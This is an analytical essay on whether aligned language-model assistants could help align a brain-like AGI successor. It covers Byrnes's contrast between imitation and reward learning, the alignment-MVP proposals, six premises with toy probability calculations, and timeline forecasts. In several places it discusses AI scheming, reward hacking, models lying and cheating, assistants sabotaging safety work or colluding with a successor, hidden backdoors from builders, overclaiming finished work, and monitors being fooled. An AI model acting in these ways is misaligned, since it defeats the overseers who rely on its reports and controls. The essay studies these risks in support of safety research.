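# Using aligned language-model assistants to align a brain-like successor

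## How language models differ from brain-like AGI

A language model, such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, is an AI that developers first train to predict large amounts of human text and other data, then adjust with further training. Some researchers expect a different type of AI to displace language models. One candidate is brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would get its abilities from the same kinds of learning algorithms as the human brain.

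Much of alignment research, the effort to make an AI pursue what its developers or users intend, now focuses on language models. If brain-like AGI replaces them, that research may have prepared for the wrong kind of AI. One reply is that well-aligned language models could help people align the successor by working as research assistants. How much they could help depends partly on how different the successor would be. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AGI safety at the Astera Institute, has given a detailed account of the differences.

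### How developers make a language model

Training starts with a neural network whose weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, are random. Developers feed it text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability. This stage, called pretraining, runs through tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data, Byrnes says in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates. To write, the trained network emits a likely next token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again.

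After pretraining, a language model continues any document in the style of that document, which makes it an awkward assistant. Developers therefore add post-training, which the PyTorch machine-learning project describes as the way to teach models to reason and to answer as people like. In part of post-training, the model still learns by prediction, but it now predicts good answers that people wrote as examples. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output and receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

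The score can come from people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network learns to rate answers as human raters would, and developers train the model on its ratings, often with a penalty for drifting far from the pretrained version. More recently, developers have added tasks that a computer can check, such as whether a program compiles or a maths answer is right. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. Models trained this way have acquired habits such as abandoning a failing strategy and trying another.

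In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that a language model's abilities still come mainly from imitative learning, or learning to produce the behaviour observed in the data. He says that when a model produces a given piece of skilful output, the reason is "99%" that people would produce it in similar circumstances. He illustrates the figure with invented numbers for a hard mathematical proof. A network with random weights might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, rising to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after feedback training and 30% after training on checkable tasks. If one bit stands for one doubling of the probability, pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%, which is close enough to 99% for an argument about orders of magnitude.

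### What brain-like AGI would be

The human brain uses some set of algorithmic tricks that lets societies invent language, science and technology from scratch, and lets individuals start and complete large projects. Byrnes defines brain-like AGI as AI that would do the same things using the same tricks. The term excludes whole brain emulation, which would copy an actual brain into software. It also excludes evolutionary search and spiking neural networks, which mimic the electrical pulses of neurons. A brain-like AGI could learn as people do without sharing any of their motives.

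*Foom & Doom 2* classifies brain-like AGI as a form of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. An example Byrnes gave Liron, a hot pot on a stove, illustrates its parts.

- The **reward function** is the rule that says how much reward the learner receives. For a cook it makes a burn bad and a meal good. Evolution wrote the human version; programmers would write the machine's, usually in code.
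- The **world model** is what the cook has learned about how things go: a pot on a lit stove is hot, and thick cloth keeps heat out.
- The **actor** comes up with things to do, such as grabbing the handle or fetching the oven mitts.
- The **critic** is a learned estimate of how well a situation or plan will turn out. It makes grabbing the bare handle seem a bad idea before any skin touches metal.

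The critic learns from the difference between what it expected and what happened. This error is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V(s) is the critic's estimate of the value of the present situation, r is the reward that arrives, V(s′) is its estimate for the situation that follows, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. Learning moves V(s) in the direction of the error. If a cook expects nothing bad and gets burned, the error is large and negative, so the critic rates that situation lower next time. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* recounts that some dopamine neurons respond in a way that closely parallels this error, which is one reason researchers connect reinforcement learning with the brain.

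Reinforcement learning alone would teach a cook to avoid a hot pot after a burn. With a world model, the cook can imagine lifting the pot with and without mitts, compare the outcomes, and pick it up safely the first time. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari games, works roughly this way, learning its own model of the game and using it to search through possible moves. Byrnes considers brain-like AGI closer to MuZero than to a language model in terms of safety, though not quite like either. Brain-like AGI would also learn continually, changing its weights as it worked, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed between training runs.

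The neuroscience behind this picture is disputed. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes says that the cortex learns from scratch within a lifetime, while the hypothalamus and brainstem hold the innate drives that act as the reward function. He says that many computational neuroscientists agree with him, but that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, and cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum think evolution built much more into the cortex. If his opponents are right, a learner that copied the brain faithfully would start with more structure than Byrnes supposes, and programmers might have to get more than the reward function right.

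### Why the source of competence matters for alignment

Pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour, which Byrnes stresses is strange. A person who hears a sentence predicts sounds, but speaking requires commands to the larynx, and no mechanism converts the predictions into those commands. People imitate each other because they want to. For example, someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does. A pretrained model continues text as people would without needing such a desire, and since human text is full of ordinary decency as well as competence, the model reproduces both. Feedback training then only has to favour the agreeable patterns over the others.

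A planner driven by reward does not acquire human inclinations just by observing people. If it sees a man, Ahmed, queue and receive ice cream, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream and learns something about what Ahmed wants. But it won't be inclined to queue, or to be pleased for Ahmed, unless its reward function already gives weight to ice cream or to other people's happiness. Byrnes's introduction to the subject makes the same point with MuZero, which would play random moves forever if its reward function always returned zero.

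Such an AI's goals would therefore depend on its reward function and on what the critic learns from it. Byrnes argues that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would make a powerful planner care whether people live or die. He expects scheming by default, in which an AI strategically pursues a goal that it hides from its overseers. His *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, gives the example of a harmless-looking rule, "it's bad to lie", that becomes a rule against getting caught under strong optimisation. He does think that a suitable reward function exists, because human brains run on reward and planning and most people are not ruthless. He guesses that the genome produces compassion and norm-following with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and a large part of his research is trying to find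 those lines.

There is little empirical evidence for this expectation because brain-like AGI does not exist. Game-playing programs of the 2010s and before exploited loopholes in their objectives so often that their builders came to expect it; one paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. These small programs show that optimisers will satisfy an objective literally when they can, but not what a planner with a human understanding of the world would do under a reward function that people had studied for years. Byrnes agrees that current language models are mostly not scheming, but if their good behaviour comes from imitation, it is not evidence against his view.

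### Whether reinforcement learning is already eroding the difference

The contrast depends on the claim that large language models (LLMs) are still imitators, but developers have been putting more and more computing power into reinforcement learning (RL). A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that this trend should at least make Byrnes less certain, and that the papers he relied on were getting old. Byrnes gave his fullest answer in July 2026, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*.

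Much of Byrnes's case rests on how much information each kind of training provides. Pretraining corrects the model on every token, while a pass-or-fail verdict on an attempt thousands of tokens long carries at most one bit. He estimates that even if training on checkable tasks took half of all computing power, it might account for only 0.01% of the information that training puts into a model. He adds that the reasoning that models write before answering remains mostly readable, even though rewards for correct answers do little to keep it so and heavy reinforcement learning should have pushed it towards gibberish. Companies also still buy human-made examples for models to imitate.

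*RL in Name Only?* gives him some indirect formal support. Reinforcement learning theory describes a problem by its states, actions and rewards. In the usual set-up for language models, the state is just the text so far, which consists of the model's own earlier actions. The paper argues that assumptions like this one make the problem degenerate, so that it does not really need reinforcement learning.

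Byrnes's critics in the comments accept most of the arithmetic but doubt that it answers the question. One pointed out that bits are not equally important. Pretraining stores an enormous number of facts that have no bearing on alignment, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for. Goals and general habits of reasoning may take very little information to specify, and reinforcement learning could be changing those in particular. Byrnes replied that pretraining also shapes goal-like behaviour. He gave the example of a base model continuing "I'm cold" with putting on a coat, and said that such continuations become actions once the model can use tools. He conceded that he could not say from first principles how fast reinforcement learning erodes the niceness left by earlier training.

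One of Byrnes's examples shows why the dispute is hard to settle by counting. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA had claimed that long reinforcement learning produces solutions entirely absent from the pretrained model. Byrnes suspected a more modest effect. Suppose a problem takes twenty correct steps in a row and the pretrained model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is almost never. If the chance per step rises to 95%, it will succeed more than a third of the time. Byrnes concludes that reinforcement learning need not have taught the model anything new. But the example also shows that a modest adjustment, repeated at every step, can make a practically impossible task achievable, and a shift in dispositions might work the same way.

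Another complication is that the two kinds of learning mix in practice. A commenter suggested that companies do this by having a person guide a model to a solution with hints, deleting the hints, and then training on the transcript. The model is then imitating behaviour that no person displayed in full.

There is good evidence that most of what a language model knows comes from human data. The evidence is weaker on where its dispositions come from, and the argument about alignment depends on that. Byrnes's position allows for this. *Foom & Doom 2* describes training on checkable tasks as a tradeoff that makes models more competent but somewhat less trustworthy, and cites users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors did. The difference between a language model and a reward-driven planner is therefore one of degree, and it could shrink with each generation.

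### The range of possible successors

AI systems can range from a language model with a better memory to brain-like AGI. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes models that write notes and read them back later, and predicts that this will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. The technique sometimes fails. For example, Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it. Because the weights don't change, such a system is still a language model in every way that matters to Byrnes's contrast.

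A further step would be a language model whose weights change while people use it. This is full continual learning, which Byrnes argues imitation cannot produce. Under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he gave the example of Joe, who spends a month on category theory, a branch of mathematics. A language model can imitate Joe before or after that month, but Byrnes thinks it cannot imitate the change in a way that would carry over to a subject missing from its data. Programmers could still write a loop that gathers new data and retrains the model. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he noted that the learning would then come from the loop. Somebody would also have to decide which changes the loop keeps.

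Hybrid designs fall between language models and brain-like AGI. Developers might attach a language model to a separate planner or a system of symbolic rules, or train an agent to act first and give it broad knowledge of the world afterwards. A brain-like AGI would start from random weights and take in human text, if at all, as one more set of facts about its surroundings.

Byrnes suspects that a middle ground between imitative language models and reward-driven planners would be unstable. He imagines millions of AIs sealed in a box for thousands of years, with no new data from outside, and asks whether they would develop new sciences, as humanity did. They would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep, and he thinks errors would pile up unless the AIs tested those ideas by their results. The longer this process ran, the less of the original imitation would remain, so even a successor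 descended from language models would end up resembling a reward-driven planner.

The reader who had questioned Byrnes's certainty disputed this too. People in the box would also judge ideas by results and bring their social instincts with them, so the reader asked why a good enough imitation of people could not do the same. Byrnes replied that language models do not capture how people learn over long periods. This is a claim about what the technology can do, and it leaves open what would follow if he were wrong.

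### Who expects a change of paradigm

Byrnes expects language models to keep improving. He told Liron that he had stopped using the word "plateau", because chess engines have not plateaued either and still only play chess. But he claims that language models will never match some kinds of figuring things out, especially over long periods, and he repeated this claim in the comments on his July 2026 post. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, an Alliancy article of September 2026, reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Like brain-like AGI, LeCun's preferred alternative plans with a learned model of the world, and Byrnes has argued that it has its own unsolved alignment problem.

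Others see a gap without predicting a replacement. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would not be solved in the next few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more hopeful and said his company had some evidence for his view. His September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* says that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". This suggests that the technology is not near its limits. Language models could still be displaced, though, since by speeding up AI research they could also speed up the invention of whatever replaces them.

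## The argument and its six premises

If brain-like AGI displaces language models and nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would make it care about people, someone will have to find out, perhaps quickly. The argument for aligning language models anyway is that they could do much of this research. A developer can run many copies of a model at once, each working faster than a person. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* claims that AI systems about as capable as people could, within months, do more research than the whole field has done so far. If those systems were also honest, today's work on making language models honest would help align an AI that works quite differently.

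Language models suit this plan because, as *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* points out, they learn to talk and absorb human knowledge and values long before they are capable of taking over. People can therefore ask for their help while it is still fairly safe. Someone pessimistic about current alignment ideas can still accept the argument, since the assistants might have better ones. Nobody has to predict what the successor will look like, because the assistants could study it once its outlines are known.

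### From Leike's proposal to Carlsmith's

Software companies call the simplest usable version of a product a "minimum viable product", or MVP. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, borrowed the idea in March 2022 in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He thought people might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment by themselves, so he proposed the smaller goal of an AI aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AIs.

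An alignment MVP would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try more things in parallel. It also would not need access to the open internet, or have to reveal everything it knew, as long as it sometimes said something useful. Leike thought the main obstacle was a shortage of people, because his field had more promising projects than researchers to pursue them. An alignment MVP would let organisations do more alignment research by buying more computing power.

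The proposal assumes that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. If a model suggests a hundred ideas, people only have to recognise the best. Leike repeated this reason for optimism in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He reasoned that if people can recognise a good alignment proposal with the help of AI, existing methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback might be enough to train the assistant. If they can't, he argued, they will also fail to recognise good proposals from other people. But developers who train a model on reviewers' ratings are teaching it to produce whatever convinces reviewers, and few human researchers have been trained so thoroughly to do that.

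Leike acknowledged that an AI that speeds up alignment might speed up AI progress even more, because the daily work of empirical alignment research is much like other machine-learning research. But he expected developers to automate machine-learning research anyway, in which case an alignment MVP would make little difference to the overall pace.

OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when it announced a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever and promised the project a fifth of its computing power. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team would build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. Leike argued at the time that aligning the next generation of model is much easier than aligning a superintelligence, AI that works things out much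 better and faster than people in nearly every field. Each generation, once people trust it, could then help align the next, more capable one, a process called bootstrapping.

Bootstrapping is most plausible when the steps are small. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that human-level AIs might begin by building a slightly more capable successor with the recipe that had worked on them. They would train it to follow instructions on difficult tasks and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to new ones. A change of paradigm makes the step much larger. If the recipe works on language models because they start out imitating people, it may fail on a planner that starts from random weights and a reward function. The assistants would then have to find a new recipe.

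In April 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, set a more demanding standard. He uses "alignment MVP" for AI labour that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He wants this because two feedback loops compete: capable AIs speed up the development of still more capable AIs, and safe access to capable AIs helps people handle the next ones. If making AI safe still depends on slow and scarce human researchers when AI development no longer does, they will probably run out of time.

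Carlsmith also argues that researchers lose nothing by aiming for an alignment MVP first. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could build the MVP too. But they might be able to build only the MVP unaided, and then need its help to get any further.

This reasoning weakens if the alignment MVP has to be a language model and the superintelligence does not. If Byrnes is right about the limits of language models, it may be impossible to build one that matches the best alignment researchers at everything, even if another kind of AI could. Carlsmith also expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control would be capable of top-level alignment research, so somebody would probably have such an AI for at least a while before control was lost. But after a paradigm change, that AI might be the successor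 itself, which nobody would yet have reason to trust.

One can still defend the more modest claim that assistants less capable than the best experts could make human researchers much faster. Carlsmith thinks such assistants could also help show that the situation is dangerous, which might persuade people to hold back.

### Direct and indirect transfer

Tim Hua applied the argument to a change of paradigm in a later post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. He asked whether work on aligning language models would still reduce existential risk if the first AI capable of taking over were not a language model. He was planning to do such work and wanted to check that it would keep its value.

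Hua assumes that the successor is at least as powerful as current language models but not wildly superhuman, and that developers can train it to do specific things. Researchers can experiment on a trainable successor, for example by deliberately giving it a flaw and checking whether their methods find it. Their tests and monitors also have some chance of keeping up with a successor that is not wildly superhuman.

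Byrnes's expectations make the premise of limited power harder to rely on. His essay *Foom & Doom 1* predicts an extremely sharp takeoff before the new kind of AI is deployed, even inside the company that made it. The successor might then pass very quickly through the range of ability Hua's argument covers. Hua regards the jump from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability as a separate problem, much like the jump from one paradigm to another. The premise about training seems safer, since a brain-like AGI would learn from reward, but developers could train it to perform a task without knowing what goals it had learned.

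Hua uses the term "direct transfer" for reusing language-model research on the successor. Researchers could run tests that look only at an AI's behaviour unchanged, and could repeat experiments in which one team trains a hidden goal into an AI and another tries to find it. Some methods for examining a network's inner workings might also carry over, if different AIs form similar representations of the world. Studies of language models' written reasoning would transfer badly to an AI that doesn't write out its reasoning. Hua worries more that the successor might generalise differently, so that a test that reliably detects flattery in language models predicts nothing about the successor. The same doubt applies to encouraging results. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) discusses an Anthropic finding that steps against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in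 how developers score it, also reduced deception and sabotage. An OpenAI employee took this as strong evidence that alignment is solvable, but the essay gives a less optimistic view of what it implies beyond language models.

In indirect transfer, people could use the aligned language model itself to help train, restrict and monitor the successor. Hua thinks language models will probably help create their successors, so their alignment would matter even if nobody had planned to rely on it. Badly misaligned models might sabotage the safety work or steer the successor towards their own goals. Developers might still cope by tightly controlling such models or making deals with them, but Hua would much prefer models that aren't scheming.

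He adds that, besides not scheming, assistants must try their best on work that is hard to check and must not announce too soon that they have aligned the successor. A model could fail at this without scheming if training had rewarded it for making its work sound finished.

Hua's main counterpoint to indirect transfer is that other people could use well-aligned models to build more powerful AI faster. He considers this the usual worry about alignment research. But a change of paradigm makes it more serious, because if assistants speed up the invention of the successor, they have less time to help make it safe. Hua also leaves open whether more people should work on aligning language models, since that depends on what else they could be doing.

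### Three roles for a language model

Discussions of indirect transfer often combine three roles that make different demands on a model.

A research assistant helps people find out how to align the successor. It might read the neuroscience of social instincts, propose a reward function, test it on small simulated learners and report the results. People then decide what to use, so they have a chance to catch the assistant's mistakes before they affect a powerful AI.

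An overseer works on the successor during training or while it is running, and may score its behaviour, flag suspicious actions or block them. Hua suggests using trusted language models in control protocols, which are meant to prevent an AI from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. Many of these protocols require only that the AI be a program whose inputs and outputs another program can inspect. An overseer might therefore do its job without understanding how the successor learns. The difficulty is that the successor may come to produce work that the overseer cannot follow.

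A builder makes the successor, which can mean writing the code, choosing the training data or adjusting the finished system. Hua gives an extreme case in which a language model teaches another AI law by carefully altering its weights and modules, instead of training it on law textbooks. A builder has more influence over the successor than an assistant or an overseer does, and better opportunities to hide something in it. It also makes the successor arrive sooner, so a company that uses language models only as builders faces the danger earlier and may get no safety research in return.

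One model could fill all three roles, but success in one is weak evidence about the others. Writing good training code does not show that a model can recognise a deceptive plan. The roles also differ in how much control people give up. Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and sound. An alignment MVP does not require hand-off, because research could run automatically while people review the results and step in only when they find a problem.

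### The premises

For a language model's alignment to help with the successor in any of these roles, six things have to be true.

1. **Time.** Assistants become useful for studying the successor before the successor becomes dangerous. The gap between those two points is the window. It may be very short if, as Byrnes suspects, the new paradigm needs little further research once somebody finds the central idea.
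2. **Competence.** Assistants can do good work on an unfamiliar architecture. Experience with language models may be a poor guide here, because there is plenty of human writing about language models and almost none about a brain-like AGI that works.
3. **Trust.** People have good grounds to rely on what the assistants tell them. They may be able to check the work itself, or they may know enough about the assistant to believe it when they can't. Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that people can test by experiment or formal proof than about research they can only think over.
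4. **Handoff.** When people can no longer supervise the successor themselves, they can pass some of their judgement or power of oversight to assistants without losing what made the arrangement safe. Later the assistants may have to pass it on again, to an AI more capable than they are.
5. **Direction.** Enough of the assistants' work goes to safety and not just to making the successor more powerful. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.
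6. **Added value.** Alignment research on language models today improves the outcome. It might not, if companies would have made their assistants trustworthy anyway. Carlsmith notes that difficulties in judging AI work also hold up many profitable uses of AI, so companies will have reasons of their own to solve them.

Recent experience partly supports the hope of making assistants trustworthy. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that as language models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But according to the paper, the improvement is too small to match the higher stakes that come with greater capability. The trend also covers only current language models, and it is unclear whether it would hold for assistants doing research that nobody knows how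 to grade.

The same premise can demand different things of an assistant, an overseer and a builder.

| Premise | Research assistant | Overseer | Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A window long enough to do the research | Ready before the successor first runs at dangerous strength | Able to add safety features before the design is fixed |
| Competence | Understands how the successor learns | Recognises harmful behaviour, even when disguised | Makes what people specified |
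| Trust | Reports results honestly, including failures | Does not excuse or collude with the successor | Hides nothing in the code, data or weights |
| Handoff | Needed only where the research outruns human checking | Needed from the start, and again as the successor improves | Needed once people cannot follow the design |
| Direction | Developers spend enough computing power on safety questions | Developers accept the cost and delay of monitoring | Safety keeps pace with construction |
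| Added value | Today's work makes the research more reliable | Today's work makes the monitoring more reliable | Today's work makes sabotage or carelessness less likely |

The research assistant's role depends least on a handoff, because people can still read and reject its proposals. It mainly needs time and people who understand the new architecture well. An overseer needs less understanding, but it has to remain reliable against an AI that may be trying to fool it.

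### An example with invented numbers

Let success mean that the assistants' help leads to an aligned successor. Time, competence, trust, handoff and direction then form a chain in which every link has to hold. Suppose that the probability of enough time is 0.6. Given enough time, the probability of competence is 0.5. Given both of those, the probability of trust is 0.5, and so on down the chain, with 0.7 for handoff and 0.5 for direction. The chance of success is

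0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.0525,

or a little over 5%.

Added value is not another link. It is the difference that today's work makes to the links. If research on language models raises the probability of trust from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of success becomes

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.063.

The gain is about one percentage point. The other four probabilities multiply to 0.105, so any improvement in trust raises the final probability by only about a tenth as much. If each of those four were 0.9, the same improvement would add 6.6 points. If only the probability for time changed, falling to 0.1, the improvement would add less than 0.2 points. Someone who expects to have almost no time should therefore place little value on trustworthy assistants, however good the research behind them.

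One percentage point could still be worth a great deal if the alternative is a global catastrophe. It is harder to say whether pursuing it is the best use of a researcher's career. Adding 0.1 to competence or to direction would gain exactly as much in this example, and nobody knows which of the three is easiest to increase. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* has the same problem in its own toy calculation, which compares making language models safer, making them more likely to reach superintelligence first, and making other kinds of AI safer, as Byrnes tries to do. Safety work on language models ranks last. But the calculation assumes that one brilliant person could shift each probability by 10%, a figure the essay calls arbitrary because some problems are much harder to shift than others.

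### Why multiplying the stages can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier stages went well. People tend to judge each stage separately, which can make the product far too low. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, an easy one where each of the five stages has a 90% chance of going well and a hard one where each has a 10% chance. Each stage then has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying five of those gives about 3%. But the chance that all five go well is 59% in the easy world and almost zero in the hard one, or about 30% overall.

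The stages probably succeed or fail together to some extent. A long window would give assistants time to improve, people time to check their work, and companies time to agree on safety measures. This also affects the value of today's work, because an improvement in trust that came only in the hard world, where everything else would be failing too, would achieve practically nothing.

Success at one stage can also make success at another less likely. Byrnes thinks that training on checkable tasks makes language models more competent but somewhat less trustworthy. Suppose that half of the possible assistants have a 90% chance of being competent and a 10% chance of being trustworthy, and the other half have the reverse. The chance of getting both is then 9%, whereas multiplying the two average chances, 50% each, would give 25%.

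Work on one stage may also change another. If better evidence about assistants raised trust to 0.6 and the chance of a safe handoff from 0.7 to 0.75, the gain in the main example would grow from about 1 to 1.5 percentage points. But developers who trusted their assistants more might also let them build the successor faster. If trust rose to 0.6 and handoff stayed at 0.7, but the probability of enough time fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the chance of success would return to its original 5.25%.

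Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make almost any plan look hopeless. For example, someone who would give "trust" a probability of 0.5 as a single premise could split it into honesty, diligence and accuracy, give each a cautious 0.7, and get 0.34. The lower number may be right, or it may only reflect a habit of avoiding confident estimates.

The product also leaves out every other way things could go well, several of which Carlsmith lists. Alignment might be easy enough to need only a little human work, or advanced AI might take long enough to arrive that people can do a lot. Governments might agree on a long pause. AI might help produce whole brain emulations, giving the field more researchers with human values. Suppose routes like these succeed 40% of the time, independently of the assistants. The overall chance of a good outcome is then about 43% rather than 5%, and better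 assistants raise it by only about 0.6 of a percentage point, because some of the cases in which they succeed would have gone well anyway.

Assistants could also contribute to some of these other routes. If they produced clear evidence that a planned successor was dangerous, and people could check it, governments or companies might delay the project. That would take time, competence and some trust, but people would not have to hand over any oversight.

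## Whether capable assistants arrive in time

The time premise could fail because capable assistants arrive after the brain-like successor, or because they arrive only a few weeks before it.

Assistants can start alignment work before a working successor exists, but some questions may need experiments on the successor itself. So it matters how early assistants become capable and how long people will have between the first impressive version of the successor and a superintelligence.

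### When assistants might be ready

OpenAI has set the most specific target. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, reports that the company hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), a Chinese report on the plan OpenAI published in June, the company thinks AI systems may be doing a considerable part of its research alongside its staff by then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as wanting this researcher to "further progress on deep learning and alignment".

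In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic ends a timeline of its own work with a stage at which AI builds and trains new models. It dates this stage "20XX?" and says it is not inevitable.

METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks. It reported in November 2026 that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although people still directed the research. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or researchers could run into bottlenecks.

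March 2028 is probably close to the earliest realistic date for the assistants the argument depends on. It is a company's target for its own product, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. All of these dates and measurements also concern research on language models, not on an unfamiliar architecture.

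### When the successor might come

In June 2025 Byrnes guessed that the next paradigm would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050, though he said that nobody really knows. If he is right and OpenAI meets its target, assistants will have between 2 and 22 years before the new paradigm appears. Byrnes himself would not combine the two forecasts, because he doubts that language models will ever become independent researchers.

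Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) in reply to people who think that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's law to estimate how long a new paradigm will take to arrive from how long the present one has lasted. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

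The rule follows from assuming that people today are looking at the paradigm from a random point in its life, with every point equally likely. Suppose that it is *a* years old. If it ends within the next *t* years, then at least a/(a + t) of its life has already passed. The chance of that is

1 − a/(a + t) = t/(t + a).

The transformer, the network design behind language models, dates from 2017 and was nine years old when Alexander wrote. The chance of an equally large discovery within three years is therefore 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. The chance reaches 50% after nine years and 75% only after 27, because the formula gives a lot of weight to very long waits. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the chance of another discovery that big reaches 25% after a little over five years.

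The answer depends heavily on which discovery counts as comparable. Alexander lists several landmarks on the way to today's models, and the formula can be applied to each, counting from May 2026. The last column allows for OpenAI being five years late.

| Last comparable discovery | Age in 2026 | Chance of another within 3 years | By March 2028 | By March 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason in writing before they answer (2024) | 2 | 60% | 48% | 77% |
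| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 17% | 43% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 10% | 30% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 59 | 5% | 3% | 10% |

The row for 2024 is a poor guide, since written reasoning improved language models rather than displacing them. The transformer fits LeCun's position better, because Alexander describes him as expecting the first AGI to use deep learning without being a language model. Brain-like AGI may belong further down the table, because Byrnes says the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs a learning algorithm that nobody understands despite decades of work. That sounds like a bigger gap than the one between the transformer and its predecessors.

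Two readers debated a closely related question in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. One said that neuroscientists have long failed to find the brain's core algorithm, if there is one, so a stall in language models would be no reason to expect its discovery within five or ten years. The other replied that computing power has only just become cheap enough, and estimated that as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime costs about $200,000 now and might cost $30,000 in five years. If researchers were mainly short of computing power, their long failure is weak evidence about how much longer they will need.

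Alexander's formula also counts any discovery of the right size, including ones unrelated to brain-like AGI, so the table's figures are too high for this purpose. He thinks growth in the number of AI researchers has the opposite effect, and treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. On the rows that seem most relevant, assistants that arrive in 2028 would probably come before the successor, but those that arrive in 2033 would have a much less comfortable lead.

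### Companies that are already looking elsewhere

Some well-funded companies are already pursuing other approaches without waiting for language models to stall. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, has founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company wants to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for game-playing programs, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, a European record for a first funding round, according to 中财网's *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能* (2026). Four of the six new "cofounders" came from DeepMind. Since Byrnes considers brain-like AGI closer to MuZero than to a language model, this company's approach is probably the nearest to the successor he describes.

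LeCun's company, AMI Labs, builds models that learn to represent and predict their surroundings. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion and reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May found current models of this kind to be brittle. In Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, co-founder Michael Rabbat says the company is still researching and building, and gives no timetable for a product. LeCun does not share Byrnes's fears. Forlini's 2026 article about him is titled *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun may therefore see little reason to delay his work until assistants are ready to study it.

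Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable".

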